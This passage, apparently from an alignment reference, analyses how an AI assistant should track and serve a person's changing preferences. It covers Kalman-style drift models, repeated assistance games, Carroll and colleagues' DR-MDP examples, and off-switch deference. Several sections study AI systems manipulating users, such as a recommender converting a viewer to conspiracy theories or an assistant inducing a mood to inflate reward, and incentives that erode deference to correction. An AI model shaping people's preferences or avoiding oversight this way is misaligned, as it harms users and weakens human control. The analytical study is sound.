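The part of the drift that Rob forecasts moves his estimate and θ by the same amount, so it adds nothing to his error. Alice could change a great deal every year, and Rob could still be almost certain of what she wants. Drift adds to his uncertainty only as fast as she changes in ways he could not have predicted from what he knows, which might include her calendar, her messages and the histories of a million people like her.

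Even a surprise may not change what Rob should do. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, study a decision-maker who chooses repeatedly while hidden conditions change. They prove an upper limit on its average loss per period compared with always choosing the best action. The limit depends on the entropy rate of the best action, which is the average amount of new information needed each period to track which action is best.

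In one of their examples, the values of two options rise and fall together erratically, but the difference between them changes slowly. Which option was better changed only five times in 1,000 periods, and in simulations the speed of the shared swings barely affected how well the learning algorithms did. Similarly, if Alice becomes keener on travel in general, every hotel gains value and Rob's choice among them can stay the same, although the change could still affect whether he should book at all.

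Suppose the better of two hotels has a 0.5% chance of switching each period, regardless of what happened before. The entropy rate is about 0.045 bits per period, so over 1,000 periods Rob would need about as much information as 45 yes-or-no answers can give to keep up with every switch. He would need no information if he already knew when the switches would happen.

### Settling down, sudden breaks and known courses

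People often change less as they get older, so the typical size of the steps in their preferences may not stay constant. If Alice's fresh variance gradually fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, with r still at 1, Rob's variance after observing would fall from 0.095 to about 0.010. If her fresh variance kept falling to zero, his uncertainty would also fall to zero.

Some changes wear off. Suppose Alice's taste also moves a tenth of the way back each period to its usual value, which Rob knows. With q = 0.01 and r = 1, his variance before each observation settles at 0.045, less than half of what it would be under steady drift. If he stopped watching her, it would rise only to 0.053, whereas under steady drift it would rise by 0.01 every period without limit.

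Alice's preferences might instead stay the same for years and then change abruptly. A 1% chance each period of a jump with variance 1 adds the same variance on average as steady drift with q = 0.01, but Rob's uncertainty varies differently over time. He can become nearly sure of what she wants during a long calm stretch, but just after a jump, almost all of his evidence reflects her old preferences. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn from the history in front of them, notes that behaviour that was optimal before a switch in preferences can become actively misleading afterwards. The danger is greatest for models that learned by imitating histories with high rewards.

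One precaution is to use only recent evidence. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) includes this "sliding window" approach in its experiments on simulated preferences, which stay fixed for the first 33 time steps and change over the next 33. A short window lets an AI recover quickly after preferences change, but it discards useful evidence while they are stable.

If the AI knows what form a change in preferences takes, its uncertainty can disappear however large the change is. Suppose Rob knows that θ moves in a straight line, but not where the line starts or how steep it is. He has two numbers to learn instead of one. After 100 observations his variance is about 0.04, roughly four times what it would be if Alice's preferences never changed, but it keeps falling towards zero.

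### What happens if the AI has the wrong model of change

In the random-step model, Rob calculates his variance from q, r and the number of observations. The choices he observes don't affect it, so a surprising choice changes his estimate but not his confidence in it. If he has the wrong value of q, his confidence will be wrong too.

Suppose Rob assumes that Alice never changes, when in fact q is 0.01 and r is 1. He gives all her past choices equal weight, and the true variance of his error after n choices is

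r/n + q(n − 1)(2n − 1) / (6n).

The first term is noise, which averages out. The second is the cost of relying on old choices, and it keeps growing.

| Choices Rob has seen | Variance Rob calculates | True variance of his error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.3 |

Rob's true error is smallest after about 17 choices. After that, each new choice makes him more confident and, on average, less accurate. His estimate also becomes harder for Alice to correct. If her preference changes abruptly after 1,000 choices, he needs about 1,000 more to move his estimate halfway to the new one. With the correct q, he would need about seven.

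Engineers have long dealt with this problem, which they call divergence. Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026) explain in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* that a filter's error can grow over time when its model of how things change is wrong. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) notes that understating a filter's variance makes it harder for the filter to correct itself later. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of methods for combining observations with models of physical systems, describes a version of the problem that arises from estimating variances with too few simulations. For large systems, one common type of filter almost always diverges unless its users take precautions, such as inflating the variance.

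Many alignment methods make Rob's mistake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that these methods assume values stay the same, even though cultures drift, generations differ and circumstances can change abruptly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train AI systems, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the AI to score well on a model of their preferences. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), applied methods often treat this feedback as static, although it may capture only what people said in a single session.

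A capable AI could check its assumption by looking at how Alice's choices differ over time. The difference between two observations made k periods apart has a variance of 2r + kq. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, this is 2.01 at one period apart and 3 at a hundred. Only the drift term, kq, grows with the gap, as in the panel studies of values. But Rob needs a long record to see the difference. He also has to treat drift as possible already, and he can learn little from a record with no breaks about how likely a first one is.

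Shen and colleagues propose a more general remedy. Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed quantity eventually settles on a single best value, even if no value fits the data well. Their method scores a belief by how well it predicts, and is designed to settle only if the model is right. In a one-dimensional model like Rob's, they show that if both methods start from the same belief, theirs always leaves at least as much variance after an observation as the Kalman filter, and the extra variance is larger when the observation is surprising. In their tests, it outperformed existing robust filters when the model was systematically wrong. Even without drift, an AI built this way would have a reason for doubt, because its model of the person may be mistaken.

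Rob could also overestimate how much Alice changes. If he assumes q = 0.01 when she never changes, he will calculate a variance of 0.095 forever. The true variance of his error will be about 0.05, but it could have fallen close to zero if he had assumed no drift. He will remain open to correction, but partly because he is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such excess uncertainty makes an AI less useful.

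### Learning to assist someone whose preferences change

An AI may also learn to help someone without estimating her preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In the paper's version of these games, the person's preference can differ in every round.

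Before play begins, nature fixes a sequence of T preferences. In each round the person acts, the assistant responds, and both see their reward, which is between 0 and 1. As in the original game, they share the reward and only the person knows the preference.

Suppose that each night Alice wants a quiet hotel, a central one or a cheap one, and that she has three unlabelled buttons. To cooperate, she and Rob need a code. Alice's half of the code is a rule for which button to press given what she wants, and Rob's half is a rule for which hotel to book given the button. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's results with the best code they could have used throughout, chosen with hindsight. They define assistance regret as

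α × (total reward from the best fixed code) − (total reward actually received),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how demanding the comparison is. The code stays fixed, but Alice presses different buttons on different nights, so Rob's bookings can follow her preferences as they change.

The guarantee holds for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), or √T if the two sides agree in advance on a way to announce new rules. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best code would have. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

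The algorithms work by keeping Alice steady while Rob adapts. Alice's algorithm plans from the preferences she has had so far and rarely changes her rule. Rob's keeps a separate learner for each button, which tracks the response that has been working well. In the faster version, whenever Alice's algorithm changes the code, she presses an agreed random sequence of buttons to alert Rob and then spells out his new rule. The guarantee therefore requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which real people may not do.

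### What low regret implies about uncertainty

Low regret is compatible with almost any amount of uncertainty. If Alice's three preferences come up at random, Rob can learn the code perfectly and book the right hotel every night. His regret is close to zero, but every morning he is as unsure as on the first day about what she will want that evening. If she wants a quiet hotel every night, his regret can also approach zero, and he may have nothing left to learn. The guarantee covers both cases. Rob's algorithm in the slower version doesn't contain a belief about Alice's preferences that could become more or less certain. It needs only the list of available actions and the reward each one earned when Rob took it.

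The guarantee also allows Rob to ignore Alice. Suppose she wants a quiet hotel on 70% of nights, and a booking scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best code scores 1 a night. Rob could ignore the buttons, book a quiet hotel every night and score 0.70 on average, which is above the guaranteed 63% of the best. The published algorithms may well do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

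The code Rob is compared with can also be a poor one. If Alice had only one button, the best code would have Rob always book whatever she wanted most often. He could match that code exactly, and so have no regret, but still book the wrong thing on many nights.

But Rob would have to keep responding to Alice's buttons for as long as her preferences varied unpredictably to match a good code fully. He could know the code perfectly and still need her to press a button. This dependence is more modest than continuing doubt about her values, and it lasts only while Rob learns something from her action that he couldn't have worked out beforehand.

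### When preferences respond to the interaction

The guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play. In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can go wrong if each preference can instead depend on the earlier rounds.

Their example has at least three possible preferences, and the person has one fewer signal than there are preferences. The pair earns 1 when the assistant correctly identifies the person's current preference and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that Alice may want a quiet, central or cheap hotel, but now has only two buttons. She and Rob may vary their rules at random, but they can coordinate their random choices only through their shared history. Nature also knows that history, so it knows how likely each rule is.

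Nature can always choose a preference for Alice that Rob will identify correctly at most half the time. Suppose Rob identifies "quiet" and "central" each correctly more than half the time. Then for each of them there must be a button that he interprets that way more than half the time. These can't be the same button, so he interprets each of the two buttons as "cheap" less than half the time. If Nature makes Alice want a cheap hotel, Rob will therefore identify her preference correctly less than half the time, whichever button she presses.

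If nature does this every night, the pair can expect to be right on at most 300 of 600 nights. Looking back, some preference must have come up on no more than 200 nights, and a fixed code that ignored it would have been right on at least 400. The gap of 100 nights grows in proportion to the length of the game, and no learning method can avoid it. With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the expected shortfall after T rounds is at least

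(N − 2)T / (2N).

This result uses the best code's full reward as its standard, while the earlier guarantee required only 63% of it. With three preferences, being right half the time still meets the weaker standard, because 63% of two-thirds is about 42%. With five or more, the same argument rules out even the weaker guarantee, because 63% of four-fifths is already slightly more than half.

Real people don't choose their preferences to defeat their assistants, so this is a worst case. It shows that the guarantee can't cover every way preferences might respond to the interaction, but an assistant may still do well when preferences respond in milder or more regular ways. Min and Russo's analysis and the random-step model also assume that the AI cannot affect how things change.

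Influence also makes regret harder to interpret. To score the best code in hindsight, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues replay the same sequence of preferences with different actions. If Rob's bookings influence what Alice wants, different bookings would have given her different preferences, so the replay no longer shows how well another code would have served her.

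## Which preferences an AI should serve when they change

In the random-step model, Rob's job was to match what Alice wants now, so his target moved whenever she changed, but his designers could have given him a different job. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she requests in future. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. If Rob were that assistant, he could know exactly how much she wanted the rule when she made it, how much she wants the fast food now and how she will feel about it tomorrow, and he would still have to decide which of these to act on. Whether drift gives him anything more to learn depends on that choice.

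### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues, who include Stuart Russell, start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an AI acting step by step. It has one fixed reward function, and the AI looks for the policy, or plan for every situation, with the highest expected total reward. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) lets the reward function change. It has five components:

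- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as which hotels have rooms.
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in. Each one, θ, includes everything that affects her evaluations, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person will next be in s′ and θ′, given their present states and the AI's action.
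- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for a step as the person would evaluate it in cognitive state θ. Every θ has its own reward function.

T covers the person as well as the world, so Rob's actions can change Alice. Each θ has its own reward function, so today's Alice can evaluate a dinner she will eat next month, when she may evaluate it differently.

A policy is best for a particular θ if it maximises the expected value of

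R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ,

with the same θ evaluating every step, whatever state the person is in by then. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best for every θ that the person could reach. When one policy is best for all of them, nobody has to choose between the different people Alice might become. Otherwise, somebody has to pick an objective, which is a rule for scoring a whole history of events, actions and cognitive states.

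### A viewer who could become a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show a viewer conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them gives him a conspiracy theorist's outlook at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Under each outlook, he has firm views about what the system should do, including what it should do when he has the other outlook.

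| Whose evaluation | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist's outlook | −100 | 100 |

His original outlook favours doing nothing at every step, and his other outlook favours showing him conspiracies at every step, so the example is normatively ambiguous. Here are the totals over ten steps if he begins with his original outlook:

| Preferences the AI serves | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
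|---|---|---|
| Those of each moment (real-time) | 100 | 800 |
| Those he starts with (initial) | 100 | −1,000 |
| Those he ends with (final) | 100 | 1,000 |
| One chosen set (privileged): original outlook | 100 | −1,000 |
| One chosen set (privileged): conspiracy theorist's outlook | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the real-time objective, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine, because the person evaluating those steps is by then a conspiracy theorist. It therefore converts him, although he didn't want this at the start. With only one or two steps, it would not convert him. Under the final objective, it would convert him even in a single step, because only his opinion afterwards counts.

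A defender of the real-time objective might reply that, if the numbers are right, the viewer is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes a point scored by one version of him is worth the same as a point scored by the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. The defender could also say that if the viewer minded conversion so much, he should have scored the first step far below −100. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers, and the two could go on doing this indefinitely.

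The privileged objective works well if the designers choose the right reward function. One well-known candidate is what a person would want if she knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put her in that condition and ask. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that people have a single "true" reward function.

### Holding someone to old preferences, or changing them anyway

The initial objective protects the viewer only because he isn't a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. If he were, the system would keep showing him conspiracies, and if he later recovered his original outlook, it would ignore his new wishes and push him back toward conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues call it reward lock-in when an AI holds a person to the preferences it learned at one time. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns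 of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people again periodically may not help, because someone the AI has kept in the same state will probably give the same answer.

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

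An AI serving Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because he wants that life at the start, even though it will change what he wants and make him miserable. Once he is a poet, he values each further step at −10, but the AI would continue even if he valued it at −1,000. An AI with the real-time objective would leave Derek alone, but it would turn the viewer into a conspiracy theorist, which serving the viewer's initial preferences would avoid.

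### Why adding the person's state of mind does not help

Perhaps the difficulty comes from describing the situation badly. If θ were part of the state of the world, a single reward function could account for it. For example, a burger might be worth 8 when Alice is hungry and 2 when she is full, and Rob would face an ordinary problem with a fixed objective.

Carroll and colleagues reply that each step begins in one cognitive state and ends in another, and Alice may evaluate the step differently in each. If the designer scores the step by her evaluation at the beginning, the result is the real-time objective, and the designer has chosen to ignore what she thinks at every other time. If the designer doesn't say which evaluation to use, the larger model still has the same gap.

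They also give a reason to doubt that the real-time score is the natural default. Suppose Rob can put Alice into a mood in which she scores everything 20 points higher. In her ordinary mood, she gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to having Rob work on her mood. In the elevated mood, she gives 25 and 20. In either mood, she would rather he left her alone at every step. Over ten steps, doing so earns a real-time total of 50, but Rob can maximise the total at 185 by working on her mood for nine steps and stopping for the last.

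### What each objective leaves the AI to learn

Under the real-time objective, Rob serves the preferences Alice has at each moment. These keep changing in the random-step model, so he never stops learning from her. He also keeps learning under the final objective, because in that model his best guess about what she will want at the end is whatever she seems to want now.

If Rob serves Alice's initial preferences, he eventually stops learning without becoming certain. Her later choices are evidence about what she wanted on the first day, but the evidence weakens as her preferences drift. The variance of his error settles at the same level as when he tracks her present preferences, because a random walk looks the same forwards and backwards. But with the earlier values of q = 0.01 and r = 1, what he observes in her hundredth choice moves his estimate by less than a ten-thousandth of the gap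 between the observation and the estimate. Rob is then fully updated but still unsure, and even if Alice objected every day, he would have no reason to act differently, since he has almost nothing more to learn from her about what she first wanted.

A privileged objective has the same effect if the chosen preferences are fixed. Rob may remain unsure what an ideally informed Alice would want, but changes in the actual Alice don't create new uncertainty about this.

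This complicates the argument from changing preferences. In the viewer's case, the two objectives that keep an AI learning also reward it for converting him, while the objectives that protect him let it finish learning. Carroll and colleagues also examine objectives designed to limit influence, but these have drawbacks too.

### Do earlier preferences still count?

Philosophers have long discussed this problem for people choosing for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) points out that some desires are conditional on our still having them later. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like swimming then.

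Many preferences an assistant deals with are probably of this kind. When Alice asked for quiet hotels on the first day, she presumably meant for as long as she liked them. If Rob keeps booking them after her taste has changed, he isn't serving even her original preference. The DR-MDP cannot directly express such a condition, because its reward functions evaluate events in the world, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation.

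Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, and he pays regularly into a fund for it. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, and it doesn't matter when someone has them, his old desires could outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. He ought then to keep paying for something he no longer wants. Parfit thinks this conclusion would embarrass people who hold that timing is irrelevant.

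One answer is that a person can ignore past desires that depended on a view he has since rejected about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible in most cases, but notes that the same reasoning applies to future desires. He takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which someone who now values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If this person may ignore ideals he has abandoned, it is hard to see why he can't also ignore ideals that he rejects now and will adopt later. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's argument that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about.

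Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who came to the subject after years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child, defends giving past preferences some weight. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She should choose the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(s),

where Pₐ(s) is the probability of outcome s if she does a, Uₛ,ᵢ(s) is how much self i values that outcome, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight she gives that self.

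Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now wants to study physics. She has a university place only because her earlier selves worked for it, so it seems reasonable for her to give their wishes some weight. Pettigrew argues that people sometimes have an obligation to do this when they have fairly benefited from their past selves' sacrifices.

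The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this sort by arguing that nobody can throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can be real even if nobody may enforce it. That answer suits Blandine better than it suits an AI, because even if Alice owes something to the younger self who built up her savings, it doesn't follow that Rob may enforce that obligation by refusing to let her spend them.

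### Can future preferences decide?

One advantage of serving future preferences is that the person who holds them will have to live with the result. But those preferences may depend on the choice. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. In a version of the dilemma in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), the reason is that marriage would give her perfectionist ideas about marriage.

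Bykvist answers that only her feelings about the life she is actually leading count. Suppose that if she married, she would rate marriage 4 and single life 6, and if she stayed single, she would rate single life 3 and marriage 7. Either way, she would prefer the other life. On Bykvist's view, she should ignore the 6 and the 7, compare 4 with 3, and marry.

In the conspiracy example, this test favours conversion, because the viewer rates each step of his new life at 100 and each step of his old one at 10. Carroll and colleagues object that the test requires trusting the judgement of future selves, which is risky when an AI may have shaped that judgement. A defender could reply that Bykvist's subject is prudence, or what is good for someone making her own choice, and that a life can be good for a person even if nobody was entitled to push her into it. That reply answers the objection to the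 theory, but it doesn't give an AI the rule it needs for what it may do to someone else.

L. A. Paul, another philosopher, sees no rational basis for a decision that changes the self, as Carroll and colleagues summarise her view. Alice can't know what being a parent is like until she is one, and by then she may value different things. Pettigrew replies that Alice can treat her future values like anything else she is unsure about and assign probabilities to them. Paul answers that a choice made this way may not be authentically Alice's.

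An AI would make both sides of this dispute more pressing. With records of a million new parents, Rob might predict Alice's later values better than she can. But if he acted on that prediction against her present wishes, he would be making one of the largest decisions of her life based on what happened to other people.

Pettigrew's weights offer a compromise between her selves, but he finds few rational constraints on what they should be. He suggests that people might give more weight to the selves most closely connected to their present one, for instance through shared memories and values. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes the present self as holding power on behalf of the group for a while and then passing it on, so it owes the others some consideration but may favour itself a little. In the conspiracy example, if the two outlooks share all the weight, the system leaves the viewer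 alone only when his original outlook gets more than about 65% of it, and two thoughtful people could easily choose weights on opposite sides of that threshold.

Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reconsiders the weights at every step may make plans and then abandon them. An AI could avoid this by fixing the weights at the start, but that would bring back lock-in at a higher level, because it would hold Alice to the balance between her selves that seemed right on one particular day.

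### Does it matter how the change came about?

The examples suggest that some changes of preference deserve respect and others don't. Jon Elster, a social theorist, studied preferences that people adapt without meaning to, as in the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Rob keeps telling Alice that the seaside hotels are full, she may stop wanting to go to the sea. An AI that accepted her new preference without considering how it arose would count its failure to satisfy the old one as a success.

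One objection to discounting adapted preferences is that it is paternalistic. Adjusting to what is possible can be sensible, and Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences on philosophical grounds. If someone loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess, an assistant shouldn't treat that interest as second-rate. But this defence is much weaker when the assistant controls which options she sees, since it could then produce the preferences that are easiest for it to satisfy.

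Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, calls the general task the problem of legitimate value change. An AI that could tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones could follow the legitimate ones and disregard the rest. Carroll and colleagues show why a formula is unlikely to be enough to tell them apart. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. The rewards and the ways they change are exactly the same as for the viewer and his conspiracy theories, so any reason to nudge Diana but leave the viewer alone must come from outside the model.

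One could answer that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the difference. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but think it would be very hard to get all of it from people. *Moral Change or Noise?* gives a real example in which some participants used fewer features of the moral scenarios in later sessions. An AI should follow their later answers if they had formed a settled view of what mattered, but their earlier answers are the better guide if they had stopped thinking carefully.

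Even a single request can be ambiguous in this way. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. He thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda, also an atheist, is deeply moved by a sculpture in the Vatican, converts, and is fatally injured on the way home. Pettigrew thinks her values really have changed, but an AI would hear the same request for a priest from her as from Bill.

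### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant because they change and depend on context. People construct preferences from reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Kanwal and Tran similarly object that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, an AI that has shaped those preferences can score as well as one that respects them.

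The role of an assistant settles some cases. A good assistant doesn't turn a client into a conspiracy theorist to make him easier to please, even if he is delighted afterwards. But two good human assistants might disagree about whether to order Alice's burger. People's ideas of good assistance also change, so instead of deciding whose view to follow, an AI could have to decide which year's standards to use.

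The proposal's defenders can answer this without a complete theory. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally help one another acceptably without having solved the problem of changing selves. Alice's friends would probably remind her why she made the rule, then let her decide. An AI might learn to do the same, though people have had much less practice noticing when an AI has influenced them than when a friend has.

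### Could doubt about the rule sustain deference?

Rob may be unsure of a fact, such as whether Alice still likes quiet hotels, and her choices are evidence about it. But even if Rob knew all her past, present and future preferences, there would be no settled rule for weighing them against each other. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI already knows every reward function the person could have and how each would come about, yet in their examples it is still ambiguous which preferences the AI should serve. They conclude that the difficulty is inherent in changing preferences and doesn't come from ignorance about them.

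This doubt seems promising for deference because no amount of data about Alice will remove it. But, as in the off-switch game, the AI has a reason to defer only if asking could change its decision. Suppose the recommender system knows everything about the viewer except which of his two outlooks should count, and it considers them equally likely. Over ten steps, doing nothing is worth −450 on average and converting him is worth 0, so the system converts him if it can't learn which outlook should count.

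If somebody could tell the system which outlook counts, waiting to find out would be worth 550. The viewer can't do this by stating a preference, because he would favour doing nothing with his original outlook and favour the conspiracies as a conspiracy theorist. The system already knows this, and it could learn from either answer only if it knew which version of him to believe.

Other people might do better, or the viewer himself might if he stood back from both outlooks. Most people who compare him with Diana use knowledge that the model leaves out, and an AI would have good reason to ask them about a new kind of case. But once it could predict their judgements about which changes are legitimate, it would gain nothing by asking. This doubt would then end, like its doubt about hotels, unless those judgements also kept changing in ways the AI couldn't foresee.

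Designers usually decide which preferences an AI should serve before it starts work. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers choose an objective, they can rewrite any DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function, provided that the state includes the full history. The AI then has no uncertainty about the designers' choice, because it is built into the reward.

Many designers make this choice without noticing. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the real-time objective. Chatbots trained on people's comparisons of finished responses resemble the final objective, since people judge after the chatbot has influenced them. Learning a reward function first and then training an AI on it over long conversations is close to the initial objective. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds that personalised assistants often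 target a user's currently inferred preferences.

Designers could also have an AI defer to Alice because she has a right to run her own life. It would then defer even if it were certain what she wanted. But the designers would still have to decide whether that right belongs to the Alice who told Rob to refuse her burgers or the Alice now ordering one. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy. The simplest rule is to follow Alice's current orders, and it would apply even if Rob had changed her preferences.

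## Whether renewed uncertainty gives an AI reason to defer

Even if Rob aims to satisfy Alice's current preferences, and so never finishes learning about them, he may have no reason to defer to her. Her preferences could keep changing for years without changing enough to turn a good booking into a bad one.

### The off-switch decision with a drifting preference

In the random-step model, θ is how much more Alice values a quiet hotel than a central one. Suppose each period Rob holds a room for her at the central hotel and considers moving her to the quiet one. He can move her, leave the booking alone, or propose the move and let her decide. Moving her is worth θ and leaving the booking is worth 0. Alice knows θ and, for now, never makes a mistake. The numbers are again this reference's illustration, not estimates of real people's behavior.

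Let m be Rob's estimate of θ, and let s be the standard deviation of his error, which is the square root of its variance. If his belief follows a bell curve, deferring adds

s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

to the value of his best decision without her. Here |m| is the size of m, ignoring its sign, so |m|/s is the number of standard deviations between his estimate and zero, where the right decision flips. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x, so Φ(−|m|/s) is the chance that Alice overrules him. φ(x) is the height of the same curve at x.

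The second term is what Rob would lose if she overruled him just as often, but at random. The first term is larger, because she overrules him only when he is wrong. The formula is a special case of the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived for people who sometimes make mistakes.

| Rob's estimate, m | Gain from deferring when he sees a choice every period (variance 0.105) | Gain after 90 periods without seeing one (variance about 1) |
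|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 0.399 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.351 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |

Rob is equally uncertain in every row of the middle column, but deferring is worth hundreds of times more at m = 0.1 than at m = 1. At m = 1, he expects the move to be worth 1, and there is only about one chance in a thousand that Alice would refuse it. After 90 periods without news, that chance has risen to about 16%, and deferring is worth nearly as much as it was at m = 0.1.

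Drift can also turn clear decisions into close ones. If θ is now 1, there is roughly a 30% chance that it will reach zero within the next 100 periods. If Rob is watching, his estimate will fall as θ does, and he will have more reason to ask as it nears zero. So premise 3, that people's corrections contain information that can change decisions, holds some of the time. Drift makes consultation necessary again, mostly for close decisions and after long gaps.

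### When to ask again

Suppose each question takes up time that Alice values at 0.02. At m = 0.1, Rob should ask every period. At m = 0.5, he should ask once seven periods have passed since he last saw her choose, and at m = 1, once 36 have passed. These thresholds count only the benefit to the next booking, so he should ask sooner if her answer would also help with later ones.

Alice's answer may tell Rob little about θ. If he waits 36 periods and she approves the move, he learns only that θ isn't negative. The variance of his belief about θ falls from 0.455 to about 0.35, whereas watching her choose every period would have kept it near 0.1.

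Some robots already weigh questions in a similar way. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a robot takes the information it expects to gain from a question and subtracts a penalty, such as one for the time a person needs to answer. A theorem shows that it should stop asking when the result is negative for every possible question. If preferences drift, the robot should only pause, because its uncertainty grows again. It would also need to check that the information matters to a decision. At m = 1, Rob could learn much more precisely how much Alice likes quiet hotels and still make the same booking.

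Ignoring the burden of questions is a fault in current systems. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tested web agents that ask about preferences they may need in later tasks. Asking selectively scored 0.400 higher than never asking, and 0.531 higher for users whose combinations of preferences were new to the agent. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking from the agent's calculation, it asked 1.79 times as many questions, and its score after deducting that penalty fell by 0.257. Even the selective agent was poor at telling which questions would be useful, with a correlation of only 0.215 between its ranking of questions and their actual value.

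An agent can estimate a question's value by predicting the answer. The household robot in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a language model simulate how a user with a given set of preferences would answer, then works out how its plans would change. If every simulated user gives the same answer, there is no point in asking. When preferences change over time, this method works only if some of the simulated users have changed preferences. If Rob simulates Alice using only her preferences from last year, he will predict her old answers and conclude that he needn't ask her.

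Waiting is sometimes better than asking. *Vision* (2026), which discusses assistants that act without being told to, gives the example of office blinds. If the assistant is unsure because a sensor is briefly unreliable, another reading may resolve the doubt without interrupting anyone. The paper also suggests letting users set an "asking budget" or postpone questions. If an assistant relies on questions to keep up with changing preferences, such a budget limits how current its knowledge of them can be.

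### Learning without deferring

Rob can track Alice's changing preferences by watching her choices, but an AI could do this forever without ever letting anyone overrule it. For example, the assistant in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated assistance games responds to changing preferences without giving the person a veto.

Asking Alice still has value even if Rob can watch her. Part of his variance of 0.105 comes from a step in her preferences that she already knows about but that has not yet shown up in her behaviour.

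But the value of deferring shrinks quickly as Rob's estimates improve. When more precise observations and better forecasts cut his variance to 0.0037, the gain from deferring at m = 0.1 falls from 0.085 to 0.0013. If asking a question still lowers the payoff by 0.02, Rob will consult Alice only when he is almost exactly undecided.

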